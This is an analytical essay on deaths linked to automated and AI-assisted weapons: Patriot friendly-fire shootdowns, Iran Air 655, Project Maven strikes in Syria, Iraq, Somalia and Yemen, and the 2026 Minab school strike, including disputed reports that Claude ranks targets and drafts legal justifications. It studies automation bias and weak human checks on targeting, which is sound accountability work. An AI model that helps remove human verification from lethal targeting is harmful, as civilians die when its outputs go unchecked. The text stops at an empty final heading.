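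An Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director because it believed he had enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley considers this hindsight, since the crew had done what the Army trained them to do. When the findings came out, more than 20 months after White's death, Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that Central Command had decided against any disciplinary action. White's father, who had flown in combat, said he did not hold the young soldiers responsible.

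The Air Force acted sooner. It barred Patriot units from firing, even in self-defence, unless its own controllers approved each shot. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for that approval, so the change effectively removed Patriot from the war.

### What the Army learned about trust

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss, asked by email how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". His email led to the study by Hawley's laboratory, which found that the Army had trusted the system naively and had not prepared its crews to supervise it. Hawley lists unwarranted reliance on the automation as a major contributor to the shootdowns.

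The RAF board had reached much the same view from the Tornado shootdown alone. It found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had little training in recognising false alarms. The Army's own board criticised training built on "rote drills". These findings are evidence of automation bias in real operations. Investigators inferred the bias after the fact, however, whereas laboratory experiments can measure it.

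Hawley goes further, calling an automated weapon with a badly trained crew "a de facto fully automated system". If he is right, the mode setting matters less than Test 1 implies, because a crew who approve every symbol add only a delay. But the delay can matter, because in semi-automatic mode the missile does not launch unless the crew act, and waiting a little longer would probably have saved the Tornado.

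Hawley also has a stake in the argument. In an unpublished 1992 paper, he warned the Army about automatic mode, and he reports that a specialist on the Army's investigating team later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened. Readers might discount his argument a little for this reason, but a separate panel came to a similar conclusion. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, found that Patriot had been given too much autonomy and that its operators should have had a bigger role in choosing targets, according to SpaceNews. The panel also blamed poor identification systems and the military's inability to combine Patriot's data with data from other sensors. It called the underlying problem "not exactly a surprise", as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*.

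Fox News' *Patriot missile problems caused friendly fire deaths* reports that the same panel called Patriot a "substantial success" because it appears to have shot down nine Iraqi ballistic missiles. Hawley counts 11 engagements in all, of which two (18%) hit friendly aircraft. That is a terrible rate, though the sample is very small. A more sceptical crew might have spared both aircraft but also let a real missile through. In a third incident, a Patriot system mistakenly tracked an American fighter, which bombed the radar.

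The Army has since added checks before a battery may fire, and trainers now teach crews to question the computer's classification. But as of 2017, training was not much longer than before, and similar mistakes still occurred in tests that departed from the script.

### The Phalanx accident

In October 1989 Lieutenant Commander Timothy Kirtley, the 32-year-old navigator of the assault ship Iwo Jima, died during a gunnery exercise off the coast of Virginia. The Navy said objects fired from the Phalanx gun of another ship, USS El Paso, had struck him and a second sailor, who survived. According to later accounts, the gun was shooting at a target drone.

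People sometimes cite the El Paso incident as an early death by autonomous weapon. Phalanx can fire autonomously, but that does not establish that El Paso's gun was doing so. In its first statements, the Navy did not identify the objects that hit the two men, and no inquiry report seems to be public.

Nobody chose Kirtley as a target, so half of Test 1 is met. The other half depends on the gun's mode, which has not been proven. Even if the gun was in automatic mode, the software's part in the death would depend on what the gun did. If it tracked its drone properly while another ship was in the line of fire, the death was close to an ordinary firing-range accident. If it began a new burst by itself in a direction that nobody had cleared, the software played a much larger part. Until a record of the gun's settings is found, the case is only a possible example.

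The Navy's investigation of the Vincennes shows that such records can exist. It noted that at the time of the shootdown, one of the cruiser's Phalanx guns was out of order and the other was in automatic anti-air mode with "hold fire" on. Reporting the second gun's mode without the "hold fire" setting would have been badly misleading.

### Vincennes and Iran Air 655

The cruiser Vincennes carried Aegis, a system of radar, computers and displays that tracks many aircraft at once and directs the ship's missiles. On July 3, 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off for Dubai from an airport that military aircraft also used. About seven minutes later, two of the cruiser's missiles hit the airliner, killing around 290 people.

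The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) draws on the ship's data tapes, which recorded radar tracks, the readouts available at the consoles and the buttons operators pressed. The tapes showed the airliner climbing steadily inside a commercial air corridor, but the captain, Will Rogers, heard that an F-14 fighter was descending towards him.

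The F-14 label came from one IFF reading. An operator queried the aircraft and received a military code that the ship's intelligence linked to Iranian F-14s. He had set the device's range to the airport, and the setting does not follow a moving target automatically. The investigators thought the signal might well have come from a military aircraft on the ground there. One officer suggested the contact could be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the ship's combat centre disputed the F-14 label.

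The reports of a descent are harder to explain. The petty officer who made them had a console that would have shown the aircraft climbing, and by the end he was reportedly shouting. The officer advising Rogers on air threats did not check the altitude on the console in front of him. Rogers was mainly watching the gunboats on the large screens, which could not display altitude in real time. He had permission to fire when the aircraft came within 20 miles but chose to wait. In the end he had less than a minute to decide, and he turned the firing key at 6:54:05 GMT. The missiles launched 17 seconds later and hit the airliner 21 seconds after that.

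This case does not meet Test 1, because a person chose the aircraft and fired. Software did not label the aircraft a fighter, either. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, wrote in his review that nobody had ever advertised Aegis as able to identify types of aircraft. The case meets Test 3 only if "detected" covers ordinary radar tracking, but under that reading nearly every modern air-defence shot would count.

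The Patriot crew shot down the Tornado because it believed a wrong label from the machine, whereas the airliner's passengers died after a crew overlooked a correct number. Teaching crews to distrust their computers might therefore have helped to prevent the Tornado shootdown but not the airliner deaths.

The Naval History and Heritage Command's *The Fog of War* says that Rogers asked about the contact by its track number, 4474, and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of a different aircraft. The computer had merged the airliner's track with track 4131 from a nearby frigate and had given the number 4474 to an American jet elsewhere in the Gulf. If this account is right, the numbering software contributed to the error even though the radar measured everything correctly.

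In 1988 General George Crist of Central Command could find no logical explanation for the reports of a descent. He favoured a psychological one from the inquiry's medical team, "scenario fulfillment", in which people under stress fit what they see to what they expect. He thought the last report of a descent may have been pivotal to the decision to fire. Crowe doubted that it would have settled the matter either way. Both men had the results from the tapes, and the analysts had lost less than 1% of one non-critical tape.

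Logs can establish the mode of a weapon, the second at which someone turned a key and the figures available at a console, but even very good logs cannot establish which figures an operator read or what Rogers would have done without the false report. For that, investigators depend on testimony from people who may have misremembered or had reason to defend themselves. And because inquiries usually follow a disaster, they don't show how often crews accept a wrong label without killing anyone, or catch one in time.

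Crowe recommended better displays, with altitude trends on the large screens. Crist ordered a correction to a standing directive under which crews marked every track coming out of Iran as "unknown assumed enemy". The directive was also a fixed rule for classifying aircraft, although people applied it.

### Whether it matters that these were not AI

One objection to using these cases is that none of the weapons learned from data. Americans for Responsible Innovation stresses that learned models fail in different ways, and the Tornado inquiry supports this. The RAF board could identify the classification criteria as too broad, whereas a trained model might contain no such rule to tighten. The Patriot deaths are therefore poor evidence of how often a modern vision model would make a mistake, and no evidence that one has killed somebody.

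The reply is that delegating force to a machine raises the same question whatever method the machine uses. A Patriot crew with a missile symbol on the screen and a minute to act would be in much the same position if a neural network had produced the symbol. *Meaning-less Human Control*, a study of air-defence systems, accordingly treats the Patriot shootdowns, Iran Air 655, and the airliners shot down over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020 as part of the debate over autonomous weapons.

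This reply seems right but incomplete. A fixed rule is an algorithm, so on the best available account White's death was a death by algorithm under Test 1. Test 2 is the relevant test for people who use the phrase to mean that an AI chose the victim, and none of these accidents comes close to meeting it. But preparing crews for the system's mistakes would probably be harder with a learned model. The Army could have warned its Patriot crews that a friendly jet starting its descent might match the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, because engineers had written those criteria down. With a trained classifier, instructors might not know which friendly aircraft to warn their crews about.

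## Project Maven's strikes from 2017 to 2025: one traced case and the casualty counts

The Pentagon began sending trained classifiers of this kind to its wars in December 2017. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for Airwars, reports that Project Maven's computer vision reached the campaigns in Iraq and Syria that month, along with an airbase in Somalia. Its dates come from *Project Maven* (2026), a book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson. The number of strikes that have since relied on the software is still secret. Outsiders can either trace a single strike or compare casualty counts from before and after the software arrived.

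### The van at Barisha

Late on October 26, 2019, US special forces landed by helicopter near the village of Barisha in north-western Syria. They raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, who blew himself up. Two cousins, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, were driving through the village in their van with a friend, Barakat Ahmad Barakat. American fire killed the cousins and maimed Barakat.

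Barakat told the American broadcaster NPR that the three of them worked at an olive press, that the cousins were taking him home by the shortest route, and that they knew nothing about the raid. NPR's *Pentagon Says 2 Men Killed In Baghdadi Raid Were Combatants* (2020) gives his account of two attacks. The first hit the van. The men fled, but one of the cousins collapsed with shrapnel in his legs. Barakat was holding up his friend's head when a helicopter fired again, killing both cousins and tearing off Barakat's hand.

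The physical evidence fits his account. According to a Syrian doctor's autopsy reports, both men died of shrapnel wounds to the chest. A former Pentagon official looked at photographs of the fragments and thought they came from Hydra-70 rockets, which US military helicopters fire. The military accepts that it attacked the van and the men who ran from it.

Maven's role became public only in 2026, in Manson's book. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi 2026), The Intercept's version of the investigation, summarises Manson's account. In that account, most of the American surveillance was focused on the compound. Maven detected a vehicle that people had missed, heading south through the village, and the ground commander then called in the attack.

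If that is right, the case meets Test 3. Nothing in the account suggests that the software made a mistake, since it correctly marked a vehicle. If the men were civilians, people misjudged who they were and what they intended.

### The military's account

A few days after the raid, its commander, General Kenneth McKenzie, said the van had shown hostile intent and come towards his forces. Central Command completed a review in 2020 that cleared the troops and classified the three men as enemy combatants. Its spokesman, Captain Bill Urban, told NPR that the van had accelerated towards a helicopter after warning shots, and that the men had then run towards the compound without raising their hands. He also said that they had not opened fire and that the military had found no evidence of weapons.

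NPR sued for the review and obtained a redacted copy. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) gives the timeline. At 11:26 p.m. troops saw the van approach a junction where US forces had fought other people moments earlier. It turned onto the road to the compound, where American soldiers were about 344 metres ahead. The troops watched it drive 165 metres along that road without trying to turn it back. At 11:27 an aircraft fired warning shots about 15 metres in front of the van, then hit it as it kept moving. NPR calculated that even at 15 miles per hour, the driver would have had two or three seconds to react on the unlit road.

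A pilot reported secondary explosions from the van, which would suggest it carried weapons, but the review could not establish what had exploded. One analyst recommended adding a top-secret annex with the intelligence showing the men were fighters, if such intelligence existed. Central Command later found no record of such an annex. Its investigators had not spoken to Barakat.

The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR's reporting. Central Command told NPR in the summer of 2024 that it was "nearing the end" of this review and would make a "final determination" about whether the men were civilians. According to Shabibi, the Pentagon never released the results. Whether the men were civilians does not affect Test 3, but it matters a great deal to Barakat, who can no longer work and has received no compensation.

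### Whether the men would have lived without the detection

There is a reasonable case that without Maven, nobody would have noticed the van, and the cousins might have driven through the village and gone home. It was dark, most of the surveillance was directed elsewhere and, on Manson's account, people had already missed the van once. Maven could sometimes detect what people missed. Lawfare's review of her book describes another raid in which an algorithm picked out someone hiding in bushes whom none of the human screeners had seen, although more than half of Maven's detections were wrong at that stage.

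The van's direction counts against this, because it was heading towards American soldiers. At 15 miles per hour, it would have covered 344 metres in about 50 seconds, and someone would very probably have noticed it by then. Soldiers who suddenly met a van at close range might have been quicker to shoot than a helicopter crew slightly farther away. Early detection could also have saved the men, since it gave the troops time to turn the van back. According to the Pentagon's own review, the troops watched the van for 165 metres and did not use that time to do so.

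The order of events is also uncertain. NPR's account of the review says that troops saw the van at 11:26 and does not mention Maven. An operator may have seen the van in Maven's output, or the sighting may have come before or after Maven's detection. If soldiers had already spotted the van themselves, the detection added very little.

The cousins died in the second attack. By then Americans were watching the men directly and judging them by how they ran. The software may have led to the attack on the van, and without that attack the men would not have had to run. But the decision to fire on them once they were out of the van did not require a vehicle detector.

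If Manson's account is correct, the detection seems to have contributed to the deaths. Nobody has shown that it was a but-for cause, and the presence of soldiers on the road ahead makes that doubtful.

An official admission establishes that US forces killed the cousins, but the evidence for Maven's role is weaker. It comes from a journalist's account in a book, and Shabibi's summary of that account does not identify the journalist's source. The account is stronger evidence than an inference from Maven's general use in Syria because it describes this particular event. It is weaker than a named witness or a document would be, and no official seems to have confirmed Maven's role.

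One could also question whether the vehicle Maven detected was the Qurmos' van, because Airwars' record of the raid cites a local report that American forces targeted many moving cars that night. Shabibi treats the two as the same vehicle, which is plausible given the place and direction of travel. A time and coordinates from Maven's log would be enough to check.

### The 2024 acknowledgement

Officials have been more open about a later set of strikes. On the night of February 2–3, 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria, after a drone killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. Later that month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, said that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," Moore told Bloomberg. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted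 strike?* (2026) calls Moore's statement the first of its kind by the US military about individual strikes.

Moore was a named official in a position to know, so there is good evidence that Maven contributed to that night's target list. She did not say what it contributed to any one target. "Helped to identify" could mean that the software found a rocket launcher nobody knew about, or that it put a box around one that analysts had been watching for a week.

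One of the strikes hit a parked car in Iraq. The blast killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student who was standing a few metres away. His brother Anmar identified the remains. In January 2025 the Air Force's chief of staff signed a condolence letter to the family, but the letter did not describe the strike. That summer the Pentagon acknowledged one civilian casualty from the attacks that night, whom Airwars identified as al-Rawi.

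Airwars and The Independent then asked whether AI had caused the error. A spokesperson replied that the military had conducted a comprehensive internal investigation and that there was "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process". The spokesperson later said that Central Command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 Moore had described.

The two answers are compatible if the investigators never looked for AI, since they would then have found no indication of it whether or not it had been used. Airwars, which has read hundreds of the military's civilian-harm assessments, says they have not examined the technology behind the choice of target. The assessments are meant to determine whether a report of civilian harm is credible.

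It is fairly likely that Maven had some part in the strike that killed al-Rawi. The Pentagon's review attributes a civilian casualty to that night's attacks, and Moore said that Maven had supported the night's targeting. But his statement covers the whole set of strikes, so Maven's part in this one is an inference. Officials have confirmed both the death and the use of the software that night, but nobody has described what it did with this target. There is such a description for Barisha, though officials have not confirmed it.

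Even a log showing that Maven had flagged the car would not fully explain Al-Rawi's death. He was a bystander who died because he was near the target, so a full explanation would also need to cover who checked for bystanders and what they could see.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Individual cases like these are rare because the Pentagon seldom discloses which strikes used AI. Shabibi therefore also compares casualty counts in Somalia from before and after Maven was introduced.

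Somalia is a natural place to try it because Maven's developers first trained its models on thousands of hours of drone footage from the country. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars. Airwars has records of alleged US strikes there going back to 2007. When Airwars published them, The Intercept (2020) explained that they draw on statements from Africa Command (the US headquarters for operations on the continent), news reports, photographs, videos, social media, and internal military documents that journalists obtained under freedom-of-information law.

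The study compares the two years up to December 2017 with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026), a summary of the Intercept article, gives the figures. Airwars documented 64 alleged US strikes in the first period and 153 in the second, and the minimum number of civilians killed rose from 25 to 79. People reported civilian deaths or injuries in about one strike in seven before Maven and in more than one in five after.

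Of the 54 additional civilian deaths, about 35 correspond to the larger number of strikes and about 19 to the higher rate of deaths per strike. That rate was 0.39 in the first period and 0.52 in the second. At the earlier rate, the second period's 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians.

The change in the rate could also easily be due to chance, because the numbers are small. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31. The rise in the number of strikes is much too large to be due to chance, so it needs another explanation.

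Maven is a possible cause of the rise in strikes. Its purpose was to find more targets and shorten the time between finding and striking them, and Bot Mutiny notes The Intercept's view that the rise is consistent with those aims. If the software made more strikes possible, deaths per strike would be the wrong measure of its effect, because a system that made each strike slightly safer but doubled the number of strikes could still increase the number of civilians killed.

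But the rules for strikes had changed first, in March 2017, when President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, a strike there had required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also relied more on private contractors. The Intercept lists all of these as contributing factors.

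The timing suggests that the orders were the main cause of the escalation, which was clearly under way when Maven reached Somalia eleven months into 2017. The Mail & Guardian cites Amnesty International's count of at least 35 air strikes in 2017 and at least 47 in 2018, and attributes the sudden increase to Trump's directive. Amnesty and Airwars count differently, so their figures cannot be combined.

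Troops may also not have used Maven as soon as it arrived. According to Lawfare, special operators who received the early software found it useless and disconnected it, and they came to value it only later, with a contractor's help. If that happened in Somalia, some strikes in the "after" period did not involve Maven, and the comparison would understate any effect it had once people used it.

### How far the casualty counts can be trusted

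The military's own figures are of little use for checking the study. The Intercept (2019) obtained a document showing that Africa Command had tracked 14 allegations of civilian casualties in Somalia in 2018 and judged two credible. The document and remarks from a former special-operations commander suggested that the command might be classifying every military-age man it killed as a combatant. Africa Command admits to killing six civilians over all its years of operations in Somalia, while Airwars' upper estimate is 170. Al Jazeera's *ماذا حدث في جمامي؟* reports both numbers, citing The Guardian.

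Africa Command replied that Amnesty's findings seemed unlikely given intelligence it could not disclose. That may be true in particular cases, but outsiders cannot check it, and the Barisha review shows how the military could classify men as combatants without producing intelligence about them.

Airwars' records draw on local reports, which may miss deaths in areas that the insurgent group Al Shabaab controls or describe fighters as civilians. An article on Hiiraan Online, a Somali news site, disputes some entries that attributed strikes to the United States because the Somali government had referred to international partners. Other forces also carry out strikes in Somalia, so that method would count too many as American. The disputed entries date from after the study's two periods, but entries from those periods could contain similar errors.

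Errors in the death counts distort a before-and-after comparison mainly when they change between the two periods. If local reporters missed half the deaths in both periods, the ratio would be unchanged. But journalists and monitors probably paid closer attention to Somalia once the bombing intensified, which by itself would have led them to document more deaths. It might also have led them to reject more false reports.

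### What the Somalia study claims

The study finds no evidence for advocates' claims that Maven reduces harm or makes targeting more accurate. It also says that establishing AI's part in civilian harm across a large enough sample is "nigh impossible" while the Pentagon withholds the relevant information. Its headline says that civilian deaths rose when the military implemented AI, which many readers will take to mean that AI caused the rise, but the text does not go that far.

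Palantir told the investigation that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians in war, but its published reply contains no figures. If Maven had made strikes much safer in its first two years, some sign of it might have appeared in Somalia, but none did.

But because of the same confounding, the study can neither show that Maven caused harm nor rule out that it reduced civilian deaths. If the looser rules alone would have raised the rate to 0.7 civilian deaths per strike, and better detection brought it back down to 0.52, Airwars would have recorded the same numbers. It would also have recorded them if Maven had had no effect, or if Maven had made a modest change in the rules much deadlier.

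A better test would compare strikes made under the same orders, in the same months, with and without Maven. If that isn't possible, researchers could check whether deaths rose by a similar amount in a country where the rules loosened in 2017 but US forces did not use the software. Either test would require the Pentagon to disclose where and when its forces used Maven.

### Yemen under two sets of orders

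Civilian deaths per strike changed far more between two American bombing campaigns against the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, than they did in Somalia. The Biden administration's campaign of 2024–25 aimed mainly to stop attacks on ships, and the Trump administration's ran from March to May 2025. Published counts give 21 civilians killed in 931 strikes for the first campaign and at least 238 killed in 339 strikes for the second.

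One attack, the US bombing of the fuel port of Ras Isa in April 2025, accounts for a large part of the second total. Reported death tolls are around 80. The last row of the table excludes this attack, assuming that it was one strike and that all the dead were civilians.

| Campaign | Strikes | Civilians killed | Deaths per strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 931 | 21 | 0.02 |
| March–May 2025 | 339 | at least 238 | 0.70 |
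| March–May 2025, without Ras Isa | 338 | about 158 | 0.47 |

The first campaign killed one civilian for every 44 strikes. Civilian deaths per strike were about 31 times as high in the second, or about 20 times as high without the Ras Isa attack. Neither that attack alone nor chance explains the difference.

Differences in how the monitors counted might explain some of the twentyfold gap. Much of the published research on American strikes in Yemen relies on Airwars' records, but it is unclear whether both sets of totals use the same method. One monitor may count each bomb as a strike, while another counts a whole night's raid on one site as a single strike. Their strike counts would then differ even if they agreed on who had died. However, only an extreme difference in method would produce a gap this large.

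The choice of targets is a more convincing explanation. The first campaign concentrated on launchers, radars and weapons stores. The second also targeted Houthi leaders, who live among other people, and the movement's income. Central Command said it bombed the fuel port at Ras Isa to cut off the Houthis' fuel and revenue. A fuel port has a large workforce and appears on nautical charts, so planners didn't need computer vision to find it. Attacking the working port would have endangered the same people even if the mission had been planned by hand.

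A study by Arab Reporters for Investigative Journalism supports the same conclusion. It used Airwars' data on 884 air operations in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia, left out disputed incidents and took the lowest casualty estimates. Axadle's *US Airstrikes in Yemen, Syria, Iraq and Somalia* reports that the study found 2.3 civilians killed for every combatant from the start of Trump's second term to May 2025, the highest ratio under any president it covered. The study linked the civilian toll to the rules on who may authorise a strike and how much civilian harm a commander may accept.

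Maven's part in the change is hard to isolate because US forces seem to have had it in both campaigns. Central Command was already using it for targeting in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. *Point, click, destroy*, a review of Manson's book, says Maven has spotted rocket launchers in Yemen but gives no date. If US forces had Maven throughout both campaigns, its arrival cannot explain why the second was so much deadlier.

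The military may still have used Maven more, or differently, in the second campaign. Airwars reports that in 2025 Vice Admiral Whitworth, then head of the agency that runs Maven, said the number of users had more than quadrupled since the February 2024 strikes. In Yemen, as in Somalia, wider use of the software may therefore have coincided with looser orders, and their effects cannot be separated using the casualty totals.

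## The Minab school strike and what its investigators found

The missile strike on a primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, may reveal more about the effect of software than casualty totals can, because military investigators have studied it and some have told reporters what part the software played. Bloomberg News published their account in an investigation that the Los Angeles Times also carried. According to Bloomberg, no other American targeting error this century has killed as many children.

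### The morning of February 28

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran at 9:45 a.m. local time on February 28, 2026, a Saturday, the first day of Iran's school week. By 10 a.m., staff at the Shajareh Tayyebeh school were reportedly contacting parents to collect their children, according to Bethune (2026). A missile hit the school just under an hour later, and several parents were among the dead.

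The officials who described the Pentagon's inquiry say two Tomahawk cruise missiles struck the building and its grounds. *Do not forget Minab*, an article in the Iranian newspaper Tehran Times, puts the number at three or more. Survivors told a United Nations fact-finding mission that missiles hit the school twice, according to MyJoyOnline's *UN experts find ‘reasonable grounds’ to believe US strikes killed 177 civilians*.

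The school stood beside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the most powerful force in Iran's military. In March, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) described satellite photographs showing that blasts had also hit at least five buildings inside the compound. In an NPR analysis carried by Michigan Public (2026), Jeffrey Lewis, a satellite imagery specialist at Middlebury College, said he saw "very precise targeting" in the pictures. The UN mission also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, so neither a stray missile nor a blast at the compound explains the deaths. The guidance software seems to have worked, and the mistake lay in choosing the school as a target.

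### How many people died

Published death tolls range from 156 to about 180. Most of the higher ones date from the first weeks. Iranian state media reported 168 dead, a figure that Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* still cited in September. Iran's ambassador to the UN said at least 175 people died, according to The Independent's *Old intelligence and AI?* (2026).

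Minab's prosecutor later gave a breakdown of 156 deaths. *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (ABC Color, 2026), a report from the Spanish news agency EFE, lists them as 120 pupils (73 boys and 47 girls), 26 staff members, nine parents and a worker from a nearby clinic. About 30% of the school's 403 pupils died. *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran* (Shalev, 2026) reports that independent investigators separately counted 157 dead, including 123 children. The three additional children may include some who were not pupils.

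The later counts are probably better. One father told EFE that he searched morgues and hospitals for four days before finding his son's remains, so any total from that first week must have been rough. The figure of 156 is also more credible because an Iranian official lowered his own government's earlier number.

### How a school stayed on the target list

The American record of the site had once been correct. The building belonged to the Guard's base until it was converted into a school more than a decade ago, according to a July report by the Associated Press in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Some pupils were children of Guard officers, and others came from local families with no connection to the base.

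The change of use was easy to see. Amnesty International used satellite images to date the wall separating the school from the base to 2013–2016, according to Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). A 2018 image showed brightly painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. The school had a website and social-media accounts, and appeared in Iranian business listings.

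At least one American analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 and logged remarks about them, but in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database used for targeting. The US government therefore had a warning for about seven years that someone reading the target's record would not have found. This step may have been the most important one, and it did not involve AI.

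As war approached, Central Command created coordinates for the site from old Defense Intelligence Agency information, according to people briefed on the preliminary findings who spoke to CNN. The Trump administration wanted an assault heavy enough to paralyse Iran's military before it could respond, and the Guard's navy ranked high among the intended targets. Staff entered the Minab site, still classed as a Guard facility, into the Maven Smart System along with other possible targets. The system's output included the site among the targets recommended for the first day.

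US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Reviewers had to do most of their work before the bombing began, so this rate is little guide to how long anyone looked at Minab. The officials say that the order for a massive opening attack shortened the time for finalising targets, and that Maven cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to several minutes. But that work consists largely of judging how each target serves the aims of the operation, rather than checking what a building is, so Maven's speed does not prove that somebody identified the school in minutes. Nobody has said publicly how long any reviewer spent on the school.

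People should have looked at the site again in the last day or two before the strike. Albergotti reports that reviewers with outdated information would have had little reason to doubt that the site was military unless they compared new satellite pictures with old ones. His sources did not know whether anyone had asked for a computer-vision comparison.

The military's civilian-harm teams might also have raised questions about the Minab site, but none of their staff reviewed it. The Biden administration built up these teams after an American drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Their staff map the civilians around a target, assess who is likely to be there and suggest less dangerous ways of attacking it. Such reviews had become routine but were never compulsory. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, dismantled most of the teams. People with direct knowledge of the cuts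 say that headcount fell by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20, and that Central Command's team went from ten people to one. These officials attribute the lack of a review at Minab to the staff shortage and to a decision to leave the team out of planning.

### The accounts from March to September

| Date in 2026 | Account | Basis | Explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early March | Preliminary military review | People briefed on it | Coordinates came from outdated intelligence |
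| March 18 | Albergotti | Former officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign | People failed to update the target list, and AI was not to blame |
| September 17 | UN fact-finding mission | Survivors, the type of missile, published reports | US forces aimed at the building and recklessly failed to verify it |
| Late September | Los Angeles Times | Officials directly involved in the Pentagon inquiry | Old data, rushed planning, staff cuts and "overreliance" on AI |
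| Late September | Palantir | A company spokesperson | No evidence that its software was at fault |

In both the March and September accounts, people left a wrong record in place, but the accounts differ on whether software then made things worse. Albergotti wrote in March that the early speculation about AI had turned out to be wrong, but the full inquiry had barely started. Much of what his sources told him was about what normally happens to a target of this kind. The officials in the September account had worked on the inquiry itself, so their statements are better evidence about Maven's role, even though they are anonymous and say they could share only part of what they know.

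Palantir has an obvious interest in its denial, but the denial is compatible with the officials' story. The officials say that some of Central Command's staff expected Maven to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, and that it is unclear why. They do not say that Maven malfunctioned. Two people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government is mainly responsible for the quality of the data, and that people who use such tools often come to understand them differently from what the contract says. Some Palantir employees work inside Central Command's headquarters in Tampa to keep the software running, so the company may have been well placed to correct a false belief about it, though nobody has shown that the company knew of one.

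The UN mission's firmest findings are that the US carried out the strike and meant to hit the building. No other party to the war has Tomahawk missiles. The mission is less certain why the US attacked a school, because it wrote to Washington three times without reply and had to rely on press reports and non-governmental organisations. *UN Report* (Anzalone, 2026) quotes the mission's statement that credible civil society groups considered outdated intelligence and poor verification the most likely explanation. It also says the mission found that the US "intentionally targeted a school building". That wording is easy to misread, because the mission found that US forces meant to hit this building while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian, but not that they knew it was a school.

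*UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, a Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, includes a detail that does not fit the other accounts. The mission said the US had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. The officials from the Pentagon inquiry describe an old database entry for a Guard facility. Both may be true, since a tip about a commander would have been more believable if the record already listed the place as a base. But if the building was on the first day's list because of the tip, Maven's recommendation mattered less. The damage to nearly every building in the compound looks more like an attack on a base than a strike aimed at one man, though it does not rule out the tip.

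The White House called the Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, a source of "unserious nonsense", and the State Department said it gave the findings no credibility. In the remarks Gulf News quotes, neither disputes a specific fact about the strike.

### No published report since the election

The officials said some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the missiles were American. President Trump first blamed Iran, and on July 14 he said he did not think anyone would ever be able to say what had happened. Admiral Brad Cooper of Central Command came closest to a public admission on May 19, when he told members of Congress that the inquiry had "correlated" the strike with an American missile.

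By September the investigators' report had been nearly finished for several months. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* had reported in the summer, citing CNN, that the military was delaying a related review of the intelligence. The report was still unreleased after the midterm elections of November 3, despite efforts in Congress to force its release. On November 27 EFE reported that the Pentagon had still not disclosed its conclusions, and it seems not to have released the report in the first days of December.

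The Pentagon has moved a little faster on another inquiry from the same war, into an Iranian drone strike that killed soldiers in Kuwait on March 1. The Army briefed the soldiers' families in mid-November. That report is also unpublished, but CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* describes a redacted copy. The Minab families are seeking compensation in an Iranian court, which held the first hearing on November 24.

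### What Claude did and what Maven did

Accounts of what Claude does inside Maven differ. Albergotti writes that it only summarises documents, whereas Military Times reports that it ranks targets by strategic importance and drafts a legal justification for each strike. Neither article names a source for its description.

The difference matters because of the legal review. A summary of old documents could mislead an analyst, but a drafted justification would also reach a lawyer, one of the few people whose task was to object. A lawyer short of time might have read a fluent paragraph about a Guard base and not checked further. But no report says that Claude wrote anything about the Minab site. Its role there is an inference from its general use.

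The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* cites a Washington Post report from March that US forces were using Maven to generate and prioritise targets in Iran. The officials from the inquiry say more specifically that Maven recommended this site.

That seems to conflict with Albergotti's statement that the military's AI mostly deals with unknown or moving targets, probably because people use "AI" for both Maven's computer vision and the function that ranks a database of known sites, which may run on machine learning or on hand-written rules. Nobody has said publicly which function recommended the school, so some of what the officials describe as too much reliance on AI may have been reliance on a ranked database. This limits how much anyone can learn about machine learning from the strike.

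Even so, much of the early coverage was about Claude, partly because Anthropic and the Pentagon had argued publicly just before the war. An essay in The Guardian, summarised in Romanian by Gândul's *AI nu a fost responsabil pentru atacul asupra școlii din Iran*, criticises the press for focusing on the chatbot and ignoring Maven, the system that planners were using. The evidence so far supports that criticism.

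### Whether the Pentagon or the software is to blame

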